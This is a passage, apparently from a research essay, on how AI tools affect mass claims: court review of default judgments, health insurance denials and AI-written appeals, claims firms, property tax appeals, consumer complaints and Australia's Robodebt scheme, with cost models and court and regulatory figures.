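
Pew reports that, in preliminary evaluations, AI support cut reviewers' errors by 53% and their time by 33%. These figures come from the experiment with law students, not from a trial in the court. They are the largest gains that *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the early draft by Worledge and colleagues, reports for any single legal requirement. In the newer version, the average reviewer was 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the tool.

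On average, students without the tool judged about 88% of the requirements correctly and students with it about 94%, so the tool removed nearly half of their errors. Reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes, though they accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

The experiment also suggests that much of the problem in Los Angeles is lack of time. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, including six with major defects. Students without AI, who had a checklist and ten minutes per case, rejected eight of 11 files with major defects, and students with AI rejected nine. The numbers are tiny, but a checklist and six more minutes seem to have done more than the AI to catch cases that should have failed. The AI more clearly reduced mistaken rejections of files without a major defect, from 18% to 9%, which helps the companies that sue.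 It would help defendants mainly by making a thorough check possible for a court that can't spare ten minutes per case.

Plaintiffs can use the same kind of software. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, proposes in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that lawyers run default papers through an AI check before filing, so that courts receive fewer incomplete ones. This would fix missing documents but would not make an expired debt valid. So far, debt buyers have had little reason to file complete papers. After Connecticut tightened its documentation rules, researchers examined 88 lawsuits by debt buyers from 2021 and 2022. None met every requirement, but the company won most of them by default. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study inside the Los Angeles court, which should show whether staff with four minutes per case use the tool as carefully as the students did.

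## Health insurance denials and appeals

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for care, the refusal usually stands because the patient doesn't contest it, just as debt buyers usually win because the people they sue don't respond. Challenging a refusal is easier than answering a lawsuit, though. The patient can start with a letter to the insurer, and language models are good at writing a clear letter from a pile of medical records. But insurers were using algorithms in these decisions years before patients had chatbots.

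### From a request to an external review

Insurers often require prior authorization for expensive services such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, meaning that the doctor must get approval before treating the patient. In other cases, the doctor treats the patient first and then sends the insurer a claim. The insurer can deny all or part of either request, for example by approving 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14.

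After a denial, the patient's doctor can often ask to speak to a doctor who works for the insurer. The patient or the doctor can also file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, an article for clinicians, reports that an answer usually takes 30 to 45 days, or 72 hours if the insurer agrees that the case is urgent. If the insurer still refuses, the patient can often ask for an external review by independent medical experts, which takes another 30 to 45 days. The insurer must accept the result.

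Initial decisions are much faster. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses figures from the largest insurers in three government-regulated markets. Their median response time for standard requests in 2025 was about one day, when the rules allowed about two weeks. KFF thinks AI and electronic systems partly explain this speed. Patients therefore wait longest after a wrong denial, and AI has done less to shorten that wait.

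### What insurers automate

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey by American insurance regulators of 93 large health insurers in 16 states. The survey found that 84% used AI for some operational purpose, 44% used it in deciding claims and 37% in prior authorization. The 84% includes uses such as detecting fraud and marketing plans, so it is not the share of insurers that let AI deny care.

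Some of this automation helps patients. Insurers approve most prior authorization requests, and Mello and colleagues argue that software could approve the obvious ones at once and leave reviewers more time for hard cases. Executives at nearly every major insurer have also told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money, according to Norman and Tahir's *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. The savings could come from needing fewer staff or from paying for less care. In Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), Mello complains that insurers haven't shared the data that would show whether AI benefits their customers.

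The best-known lawsuits concern two programs that are older than ChatGPT. One is nH Predict, which UnitedHealth began using in 2019 to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans now cover more than half of people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those over 65. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off their care. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions.

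The federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how it evaluated and paid the staff who used it, but not the source code. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, so a jury may still not have heard whether the program or a doctor made the decisions four years after the families sued.

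The court also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict. This is the strongest public evidence against the software, but UnitedHealth also brought in naviHealth, which managed these cases, at about the same time. The increase could have come as much from naviHealth's staff and their targets as from the software. The documents on staff pay may help separate these causes.

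Cigna's PxDx program checks whether the procedure a doctor billed for matches the patient's diagnosis. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that its doctors used the program to deny thousands of claims at a time "without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company's reply that the plaintiffs have no facts showing an unlawful scheme. A judge later ruled that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, after Cigna submitted a statement from one of its doctors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Under the schedule both sides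 proposed, arguments over whether the case can be a class action would run until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

These cases concern particular programs, and national figures don't show a general surge in denials. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% of prior authorization requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024 (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Insurers selling individual policies on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, about the same as the year before (KFF, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026). But doctors and hospitals report more denials, and national averages could hide an increase in particular kinds of care.

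### When refusing a valid claim pays

Suppose an insurer refuses a claim that it ought to pay. C is the size of the claim, a is the share of patients who appeal, w is the share of appeals that succeed, and k is what it costs the insurer to handle an appeal. The insurer keeps C at first. When a patient appeals, it spends k and, with probability w, pays C after all. Its average gain from refusing is therefore

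C − a(wC + k).

If an appeal over a $1,000 claim costs $300 to handle and succeeds 80% of the time, each appeal costs the insurer $1,100 on average. Refusing such claims is therefore cheaper than paying them as long as fewer than about 91% of patients appeal (1,000/1,100).

A penalty for each wrongful denial would reduce the insurer's gain, but if the insurer pays it only when an appeal succeeds, the penalty has to be very large to make up for the denials that nobody appeals. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024. The table uses the same $1,000 claim.

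| Share of patients who appeal | Insurer's average gain from refusing | Penalty per successful appeal that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $989 | about $123,600 |
| 11.5% | $874 | about $9,500 |
| 50% | $450 | $1,125 |
| 91% | about zero | none |

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs are trying to avoid this problem by arguing, in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that customers overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. If a court accepted this, the cost to the insurer would depend on how many people bought the plan, not on how many appealed. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that customers can't sue over prices filed with a regulator.

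Requiring a doctor to review every denial adds a cost, but that cost mainly deters insurers from refusing small claims. If a review costs $100, refusing a $1,000 claim is still profitable for the insurer until about 82% of patients appeal. Refusing a $100 claim without review is profitable until about 26% of patients appeal, but it is never profitable with a $100 review. The larger benefit comes when a doctor reads the file, sees that the claim is valid and approves it. Mello and colleagues doubt that this happens reliably. They worry that software for gathering and summarising evidence gives reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow its recommendations. They want doctors to review complex requests without an AI summary that recommends denial, even if this saves less time.

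Patients with a chatbot will appeal more often, which reduces the insurer's gain from refusing claims. But insurers can also use AI to answer appeals. If that cuts the handling cost from $300 to $100 per appeal, refusing claims is profitable even if every patient appeals. The insurer would spend $100 on each appeal and save an average of $200, because one appeal in five fails.

Insurers approve more than 90% of Medicare Advantage requests, although the formula, taken literally, predicts that they would refuse almost everything. It leaves out regulators, lawsuits for bad faith and customers who switch insurers. American insurers must also spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, depending on the market, or refund the difference, so they can't keep all the money they save by denying claims. The formula is better at explaining why wrong denials persist, because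 an insurer whose software makes mistakes in its favour loses little by leaving them uncorrected.

It also assumes that the insurer doesn't know who will appeal. For *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, Rogin, Mufson and Immell interviewed Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, who worries that insurers could use AI and years of claims data to identify people who are unlikely to appeal, or who are so ill that they would die before the appeal ended. Suppose 95% of patients appeal. Refusing all their $1,000 claims would lose the insurer $45 a claim on average, but refusing only the 5% who won't appeal would gain it $1,000 each. As with debt suits, a high response rate protects people who don't respond only while the company can't tell who they are.

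Oliva presents this as a danger, and there seems to be no public evidence that an insurer has done it. She expects an arms race in which insurers respond to patients' improving tools with better ones, and patients have fewer resources. She would prefer regulators to check that insurers' tools make accurate decisions in the first place, which would also protect people who never appeal.

### How often patients appeal and win

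Insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Patients then took only about 5,900 cases to external review. One reason is that many people don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and most of the rest were unsure.

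Patients are probably less passive than an appeal rate of 0.3% suggests. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a Commonwealth Fund survey of more than 4,500 privately insured adults of working age, in which 21% said that they or a family member had been denied coverage in the past year. About half of those people had appealed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an insurer may deny a claim that is a duplicate or lacks a code without the patient ever hearing about it, whereas survey respondents remember the denials that left them with a bill or without care. In the HealthCare.gov data, 25% of the reasons for denial were administrative and only 5% were that the care was not medically necessary. The value of a for the denials that matter to patients could be much closer to 50% than to 1%. Even at 50%, the insurer gains $450 by refusing the $1,000 claim in the example.

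Success rates vary widely between programmes:

| Type of appeal | Year | Denials reversed, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment, internal | 2024 | 34% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | 43% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | 47% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, all insurers | 2024 | 81%, including partial reversals |
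| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | 67% |
| New York, external review | 2019 | 38% |
| New York, external review | 2025 | almost 53% |

Medicaid managed care means private plans for people on low incomes. The two Medicare Advantage figures don't necessarily show a fall, because the 2025 figure covers only standard requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. KFF suggests that rates in Medicare Advantage may be high because a denial the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to consider the first appeal carefully. In the other programmes, the patient has to request the independent review.

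People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, so an 81% reversal rate doesn't mean that 81% of denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 100 of them are mistakes. If half of the people with a wrong denial appeal, and 2% of the others do, there are 68 appeals. A perfect reviewer would reverse 50 of them, or 74%, although only 10% of the denials were wrong. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes social media posts about the lawsuit that repeat the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, so the figure has the same problem. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have sent a missing document only with the appeal.

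In New York, both the number of appeals and the success rate have gone up. Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues analysed 51,394 external reviews that ended between May 2019 and December 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that reviewers reversed 38% of denials in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025. For home health care, they reversed 78% over the whole period, according to MHANYS's *Huge rates of insurance denials get overturned by independent review experts*. If AI were mainly adding weak appeals, the success rate should have fallen. Better-prepared appeals, worse decisions by insurers or more lenient reviewers could explain the increase, but the study doesn't show which of these happened.

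Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reports that another study counted 33,259 New York cases from 2019 to 2023. If the two studies used the same records, New York's reviewers decided about 7,000 cases a year in that period and about 9,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. But the growth started before AI appeal tools. AUANews' *Leaving No Stone Unturned*, published in December 2022, found that appeals over urological care in New York had nearly doubled since 2019. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023. It was 11.5% in 2024, as chatbots were spreading.

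These figures don't show whose appeals increased, because they don't separate patients using chatbots from hospital appeals departments or record patients' income or education. In 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, so appeal rates seem to depend heavily on the insurer and its doctors.

### Tools that write appeals

Organisations such as Claimable, Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance offer AI tools for appeals. The patient uploads the denial letter and medical records, and the software drafts an appeal that answers the insurer's stated reason. Oliva says such services generally charge $40 or $50. If 34% of appeals succeed, the rate for HealthCare.gov appeals, a $40 fee is worth paying on claims above about $118, leaving aside the patient's time. A free chatbot can do much of the same work.

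These tools can also draw on decisions in other patients' cases. Unell gives the example of an insurer that won't pay for an MRI until the patient has had an X-ray. If California's regulator has reversed a similar denial, the tool can use the regulator's reasoning in the appeal. Insurers could already learn from thousands of past disputes, and a shared tool gives a patient who rarely appeals a small part of that experience.

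It is unknown whether patients win more often with these tools. Mello and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI works in insurance settings is still scarce. A company's self-reported success rate covers only customers who sought help, paid or free, and they may have had stronger cases than other patients. The rate should also be compared with the average for the same type of insurance, since 70% would be double the average for HealthCare.gov claims but below the 2024 average for Medicare Advantage.

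A good appeal letter doesn't help with some denials. In the HealthCare.gov data, 13% of the reasons for denial were that the plan doesn't cover the service. The doctor's office can often resolve an administrative denial by correcting a code and resending the claim. Mello and colleagues expect AI to help prevent these denials by finding the relevant records and checking that a request is complete before anyone sends it.

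### Hospitals, insurers and who pays

Hospitals and doctors deal with insurers repeatedly, and they contest denials much more often than patients do. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a 2026 study of a large claims database, found that Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 20.0% of inpatient claims and later reversed 58.5% of those denials, leaving 8.3% of claims unpaid. Commercial insurers denied 14.9% and reversed 72.8% of the denials. The reversal rates are shares of all denials, including those nobody appealed. By contrast, HealthCare.gov patients appealed only 0.3% of denials, although KFF's count leaves out claims that an insurer paid after the doctor resubmitted them. The 2026 study also found that denials affected hospitals and clinics serving poor patients most, so providers don't all have the same advantage.

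The larger providers can also sue. *Texas hospitals sue Independence Blue Cross over denied claims* (LaPointe, 2026) reported in September 2026 that five hospitals affiliated with HCA, a large hospital chain, had sued an insurer. The hospitals say they still get stuck in red tape under a programme for patients insured by a Blue Cross company in another state, despite an earlier $2.8 billion settlement.

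The effects of AI could cancel out if both sides use it, as the contest model predicts when costs fall equally, but Mello and colleagues describe a way it could favour insurers. Some tools predict which denials a hospital is likely to get reversed, based on the insurer's past behaviour. If an insurer rejects a certain kind of appeal often enough, the tool predicts that such appeals will fail. The hospital then stops filing them, and the insurer has even less reason to change.

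Hospitals and doctors can use AI to increase their bills as well as to defend them. An American doctor bills for a visit using a code based on the visit's complexity, and the notes must support the code. Software that listens to the visit and writes the notes can record problems that a tired doctor would have left out. If a clinic has 10,000 visits a year and fuller notes move a tenth of them from a $130 code to a $185 one, its income rises by $55,000 for the same care. Some of that would be money the clinic was always entitled to and some could come from exaggeration, but a higher average bill doesn't show how much is due to each. Insurers can respond by paying for a lower code than the one billed, which starts another round of appeals.

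Patients pay part of a higher bill directly if they haven't reached their deductible, the amount they must spend before the insurance starts paying. The insurer pays the rest and can raise next year's premiums. But most insured Americans under 65 are in plans where a private employer pays the claims and hires an insurer to administer them. An insurer in that role doesn't keep the money when it refuses a claim, so it has much less reason to refuse, whether the claim is valid or inflated. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers are now suing UnitedHealth on roughly these grounds, accusing it of charging undisclosed fees and approving claims it should have denied (Emerson 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*).

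## Complaints, benefit appeals, property tax appeals and compensation claims

Some claims are too small and too standard for anyone to hire a lawyer, such as a claim for the €250 an airline owes for a late flight, or an appeal when a town values a house €20,000 too high. Software handles such claims well because the same few facts decide nearly all of them. Claims firms, which pursue many small claims for individuals in return for a fee or a share of the proceeds, were automating them long before ChatGPT. Their record shows how institutions react when claims against them become cheap to make.

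### Claims firms before language models

European Union law entitles air passengers to between €250 and €600, depending mainly on distance, if they arrive at least three hours late and the airline could have avoided the cause. A firm can check most of this against flight and weather records. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) treats flight delays as a long-established market for firms that send templated claims in bulk. AirHelp, one of the largest, keeps 35% of the compensation, or 50% if it has to take legal action, so the passenger receives €162.50 or €125 from a €250 claim. This is a good deal for passengers who would never have claimed, but not for those who could have filled in the airline's own form. In Germany, where these firms routinely sue, courts received more than 100,000 passenger lawsuits in 2023.

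Ryanair responded by telling customers to claim from it themselves, and by paying them directly even when a firm had made the claim. The firm then had to chase its own clients for its fee. Bott & Co, an English law firm that handled thousands of these claims, sued Ryanair, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the firm could recover its fees from the airline.

Dutch claims firms earned their money from the state. Dutch municipalities value every home each year for tax, and owners can object. If an objection succeeds, the municipality pays a standard amount towards the cost of professional help. *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking* (2021), by COELO, a Dutch research centre on local government finance, reports that the homeowner often pays the firm nothing. The firm keeps the cost award, while the owner keeps the tax saving. *Rapport onderzoek afhandeling bezwaren no cure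 no pay WOZ 2024* (2024), by the Waarderingskamer, the national supervisor of these valuations, reports that objections more than doubled in 2023 and that firms filed 44.1% of those about homes. The government reported to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that about four in ten objections about homes succeeded at least in part.

The judiciary complained that bulk cases were overloading the tax courts. From January 2024, a new law cut the award to a quarter of the usual amount when an objection lowers the valuation. It also requires municipalities to pay the owner, not the firm. Suppose the award was €500, four in ten objections succeed, and each objection costs the firm €60 to file. The firm would have made €140 per objection on average (€200 − €60). With an award of €125, it loses €10. If AI then cuts the filing cost to €30, the firm makes €20 and has a reason to start filing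 again.

Owners objected to 3.9% of home valuations in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, less than half the 2023 rate, according to the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025). The law may not explain all of this fall. *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025) reports that firms still file about half of all objections, so objections that owners file themselves must have fallen at least as steeply, although the law took nothing away from those owners. The Waarderingskamer attributes part of the fall to slower growth in house prices, which probably matters more than is apparent from the headline figures.

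In American mass arbitration, cheap claims can turn a company's own rules against it. Many companies require customers and workers to give up class actions and take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. Few people bother over a small sum. But the company usually pays most of the arbitration fees, so a law firm with thousands of clients can run up a large bill before anyone considers the merits. The lawyers typically work for a share of the proceeds, often a third or more. In 2020, a federal judge ordered DoorDash, a food delivery company, to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 each, the fees came to about $9.5 million. Amazon faced some 75,000 claims over recordings made by its Alexa devices, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause. Other companies kept their clauses but rewrote them so that arbitrators hear a few test cases while the rest wait.

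The airline, the Dutch parliament and the American companies all targeted the claims firm's income or leverage. Someone who writes her own claim with a chatbot has no intermediary to target. An institution that wants fewer claims like hers has to make claiming harder for everybody. Otherwise, it has to find a cheaper way to process them.

### Who appeals property taxes

American counties also estimate what each home is worth, and their errors are systematic. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) compared assessed values with sale prices among homes facing the same tax rates and served by the same local governments. Black and Hispanic homeowners had a 10–13% higher tax burden than white homeowners, an extra $300 to $390 a year for the median minority homeowner. Just over half of this gap arises between neighbourhoods, because assessors' models give less weight to local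 conditions than buyers do.

Appeals explain part of the rest. Avenancio-León and Howard matched 2002 to 2015 records from Cook County, which includes Chicago, and compared people in the same small neighbourhood and year.

| Step | Average | Difference for Black homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Wins the appeal | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Size of the reduction | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

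Each difference is small, but they multiply and recur every year. Avenancio-León and Howard estimate that appeals widen the gap by about 0.2% a year, which accounts for roughly half of the difference between neighbours over the 14 years that a typical owner stays.

The table also allows a rough estimate of what an appeal-writing tool could do. Multiplying the averages gives a reduction in assessed value of about 1.18% a year per homeowner, against 1.01% for Black homeowners once the three disadvantages are included. If a tool made Black homeowners as likely to appeal as others and changed nothing else, their figure would rise to about 1.10%, closing about half of the gap. Closing the other half would take better appeals or fairer decisions. If the tool spread first among people who already appeal, the gap would grow.

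Nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis for the years since chatbots arrived, so it is unknown which of these has happened. Earlier work cited by Avenancio-León and Howard found that appeals in Cook County made the tax more regressive, largely because the owners of the most overvalued homes did not appeal. Assessors could reduce the inequality more than any appeal tool could. Avenancio-León and Howard calculate that a simple method using public price indices for each postcode could remove up to 70% of it, including for people who never appeal.

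### AI-written complaints about banks and credit agencies

The best evidence on who uses AI to complain, and whether it works, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator. It forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which may offer relief (money or another remedy, such as a corrected record). The bureau also published the text of many complaints, with the writer's postcode.

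Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints. They estimated the share of AI-assisted writing in the whole collection rather than classifying each complaint. The estimate rose from 1.5%, which reflects false positives, to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Use was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). It was also slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9% against 17.4%), the reverse of the usual pattern for new technology. But these are area averages, so the people using AI in areas with fewer graduates may still be the graduates.

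In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran an AI detector on 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored at least 99%, which gave a lower share of AI-written complaints, 9.8%, by the end of the period. Companies gave relief in 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the human-written ones.

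That difference could arise because people who use AI have better cases or are more persistent. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used two facts about the writer's postcode that predict AI use: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. If neither affects a company's decision in any other way, any difference in relief linked to them must come from AI use. On that assumption, they estimate that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). As a check, they tested 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that the two postcode measures did not predict relief.

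They also conclude that AI is an "equalizer", because the people who adopted it would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. The evidence for this is weaker. In their simplest model, the coefficient for that tendency is 0.005, compared with 0.069 for the gain from AI.

Three experiments with 1,010 people tested whether better writing alone could produce the gain. Participants acted as complaint handlers and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to offer money. Some complaints were originals, and others were versions that ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher among both the general public and people who had worked in finance. When Shin and colleagues matched the versions for length, the gain was 0.17. In a pilot study, real complaints that had won money scored 0.53 points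 higher than those that had not, so the gain from editing was between a third and three-fifths of that difference.

The handlers in these experiments saw a mix of polished and unpolished complaints, as companies did in 2023. If nearly everyone polishes their complaint, polish may stop distinguishing anyone, and the gain could shrink. The study supports the claim that AI improves the odds of people who complain, but Shin and colleagues point out that their complaint records can't show whether AI brought in people who would not otherwise have complained.

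Complaints to the bureau have since risen sharply, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026)). The bureau blames credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit records, and social media influencers. More than five million of the 2025 complaints were about credit reporting, compared with roughly 150,000 in 2019 (Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026)). Nobody has measured how many of these complaints AI wrote. Credit repair firms also complicate the earlier result, since some of the AI-written complaints may have come from these firms and not from individuals working alone.

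The bureau then made it harder for everyone to complain. In February 2026, it began warning people not to complain about a credit report unless they had already disputed it with the credit agency, and required them to accept statements about their eligibility that consumer advocates call "onerous and legally dubious" (NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026)). By June, it had introduced two-factor login and told third parties to disclose their involvement, according to the CFPB. In August, it announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints, calling them one-sided (Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026)), so researchers will not be able to repeat either study on new complaints. By November, complaints were still rising while fewer people got relief (News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB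 cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026)), but cuts at the bureau could explain the drop in relief just as well as weaker complaints could.

### What public bodies have counted

Complaints have risen sharply at many public bodies. The figures below come from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?*, the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, the European Ombudsman, Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints* and Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*.

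| Complaints about | Period | Number | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English councils and social care | 2025–26 | 27,625 | +33% |
| Welsh public services and councillors | 2025–26 | 4,507 | +27% |
| Lawyers in England and Wales | 2025–26 | over 14,000 | +37% |
| EU institutions | 2025 | 3,490 | +54% |
| Australian financial firms | First quarter of 2026 | over 30,000 | +23% |

These are official counts of complaints, not of AI use, and the bodies explain them differently. The European Ombudsman believes that part of its increase came from AI tools suggesting the office to people who ask for help. That would be an entry effect, in which more people complain because they learn that a remedy exists. The English local government ombudsman doesn't mention AI and attributes its increase to a growing gap between what residents expect and what councils provide. Complaints to it about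 benefits and tax rose fastest, by 65%. Cases in which it found that the council had already dealt with the complaint properly rose by 20%, less than complaints overall. If AI were mainly adding baseless complaints, those cases should have grown faster than the total.

For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad rise in complaints. When he tried popular chatbots, they explained where to complain and offered a draft. He thinks it would be surprising if AI played no part in the rise, but calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal".

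The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is an exception, because its caseload has been falling back towards older levels even though people plainly use AI in its cases. In a small sample, up to a third of replies to its initial assessments looked AI-written, and some cited invented laws or past decisions (Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*). In April 2025, it began charging claims firms and other professional representatives up to £250 a case, while individuals still complain for free. In the following year, consumers or their friends and family brought about 82% of cases, and the share withdrawn or abandoned fell from 35% to 18% (Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). Claims firms seem to have driven much of the earlier volume, and the fee did not keep ordinary people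 from complaining.

Elsewhere the evidence is mostly what staff and lawyers have noticed:

- Ireland's data protection regulator reports a surge in complaints as people use AI to write them, and asks them to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission*).
- A Welsh council's annual report notes more social services complaints that AI probably helped to write (Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).
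- British schools describe long complaints that are confident and wrong about the law (CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*).
- The UK Information Commissioner has issued guidance on AI-generated requests for government information, some of which misquote legislation (ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026)).

In planning, the loudest complaints about AI-assisted objections come from people with an interest in the outcome. Down and Booth (2025) quote the head of a land consultancy, who says that residents decide they dislike a scheme and then ask a computer why. The same could be said of a resident who hires a planning lawyer. There seems to be no official count of AI-drafted employment tribunal claims. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, quote the head of civil justice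 in England and Wales, who expects many more tribunal claims and says that almost every self-represented litigant now uses AI. A survey reported in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* gives a much lower figure, though it covers everyone with a legal problem, not just those who go to court.

The clearest example in benefit appeals is Germany, where some social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues, who collected this example, say claimants now contest refusals more often because it is easy, and there is no evidence that their chances of success have improved.

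Schmitz and colleagues gathered 84 such surges in 11 countries, from 2,288 candidate services. Government officials blamed AI for 58 of them, and only outside sources did so for the other 26. The collection includes only surges that somebody had blamed on AI, so it can't show how much of the growth AI caused, as they acknowledge. It is better evidence of how governments respond. Governments introduced their own AI tools in 25% of the cases, added friction such as access limits in 17% and made small changes to the service in 15%. Friction is the quickest to introduce, but it could exclude some of the people AI had brought to the service.

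### Robodebt, the state's automated claims

Governments can also automate claims against individuals, and Australia did so without any language model. From 2015, under the scheme known as Robodebt, the government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

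Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, it calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$510 a fortnight, or A$6,630 in total. She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to find payslips that may be several years old. Staff had previously checked such mismatches, sometimes by asking employers. Automation raised the number of these interventions from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week and left the checking to the person accused.

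According to a 2021 judgment of Australia's Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was around A$4,000, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Individual appeals succeeded but did not stop the scheme. In March 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not lodge an appeal, which would have risked a binding precedent, and kept using the method for everyone else. Galanter's repeat players behave the same way when they settle cases they might lose. In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid took one woman's case to the Federal Court as a test case, but the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court nothing to decide. The lawyers then found a second client, Deanna Amato. In November 2019, the government announced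 that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and soon afterwards conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

A chatbot could have helped many of those 433,000 people to write an appeal and list the payslips they needed. Enough appeals might have made the scheme too expensive to run. But each successful appeal cancelled one debt without changing the method, which ended only because an organisation was willing to bring a second test case. A class action then won A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

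## Finding and using tax loopholes

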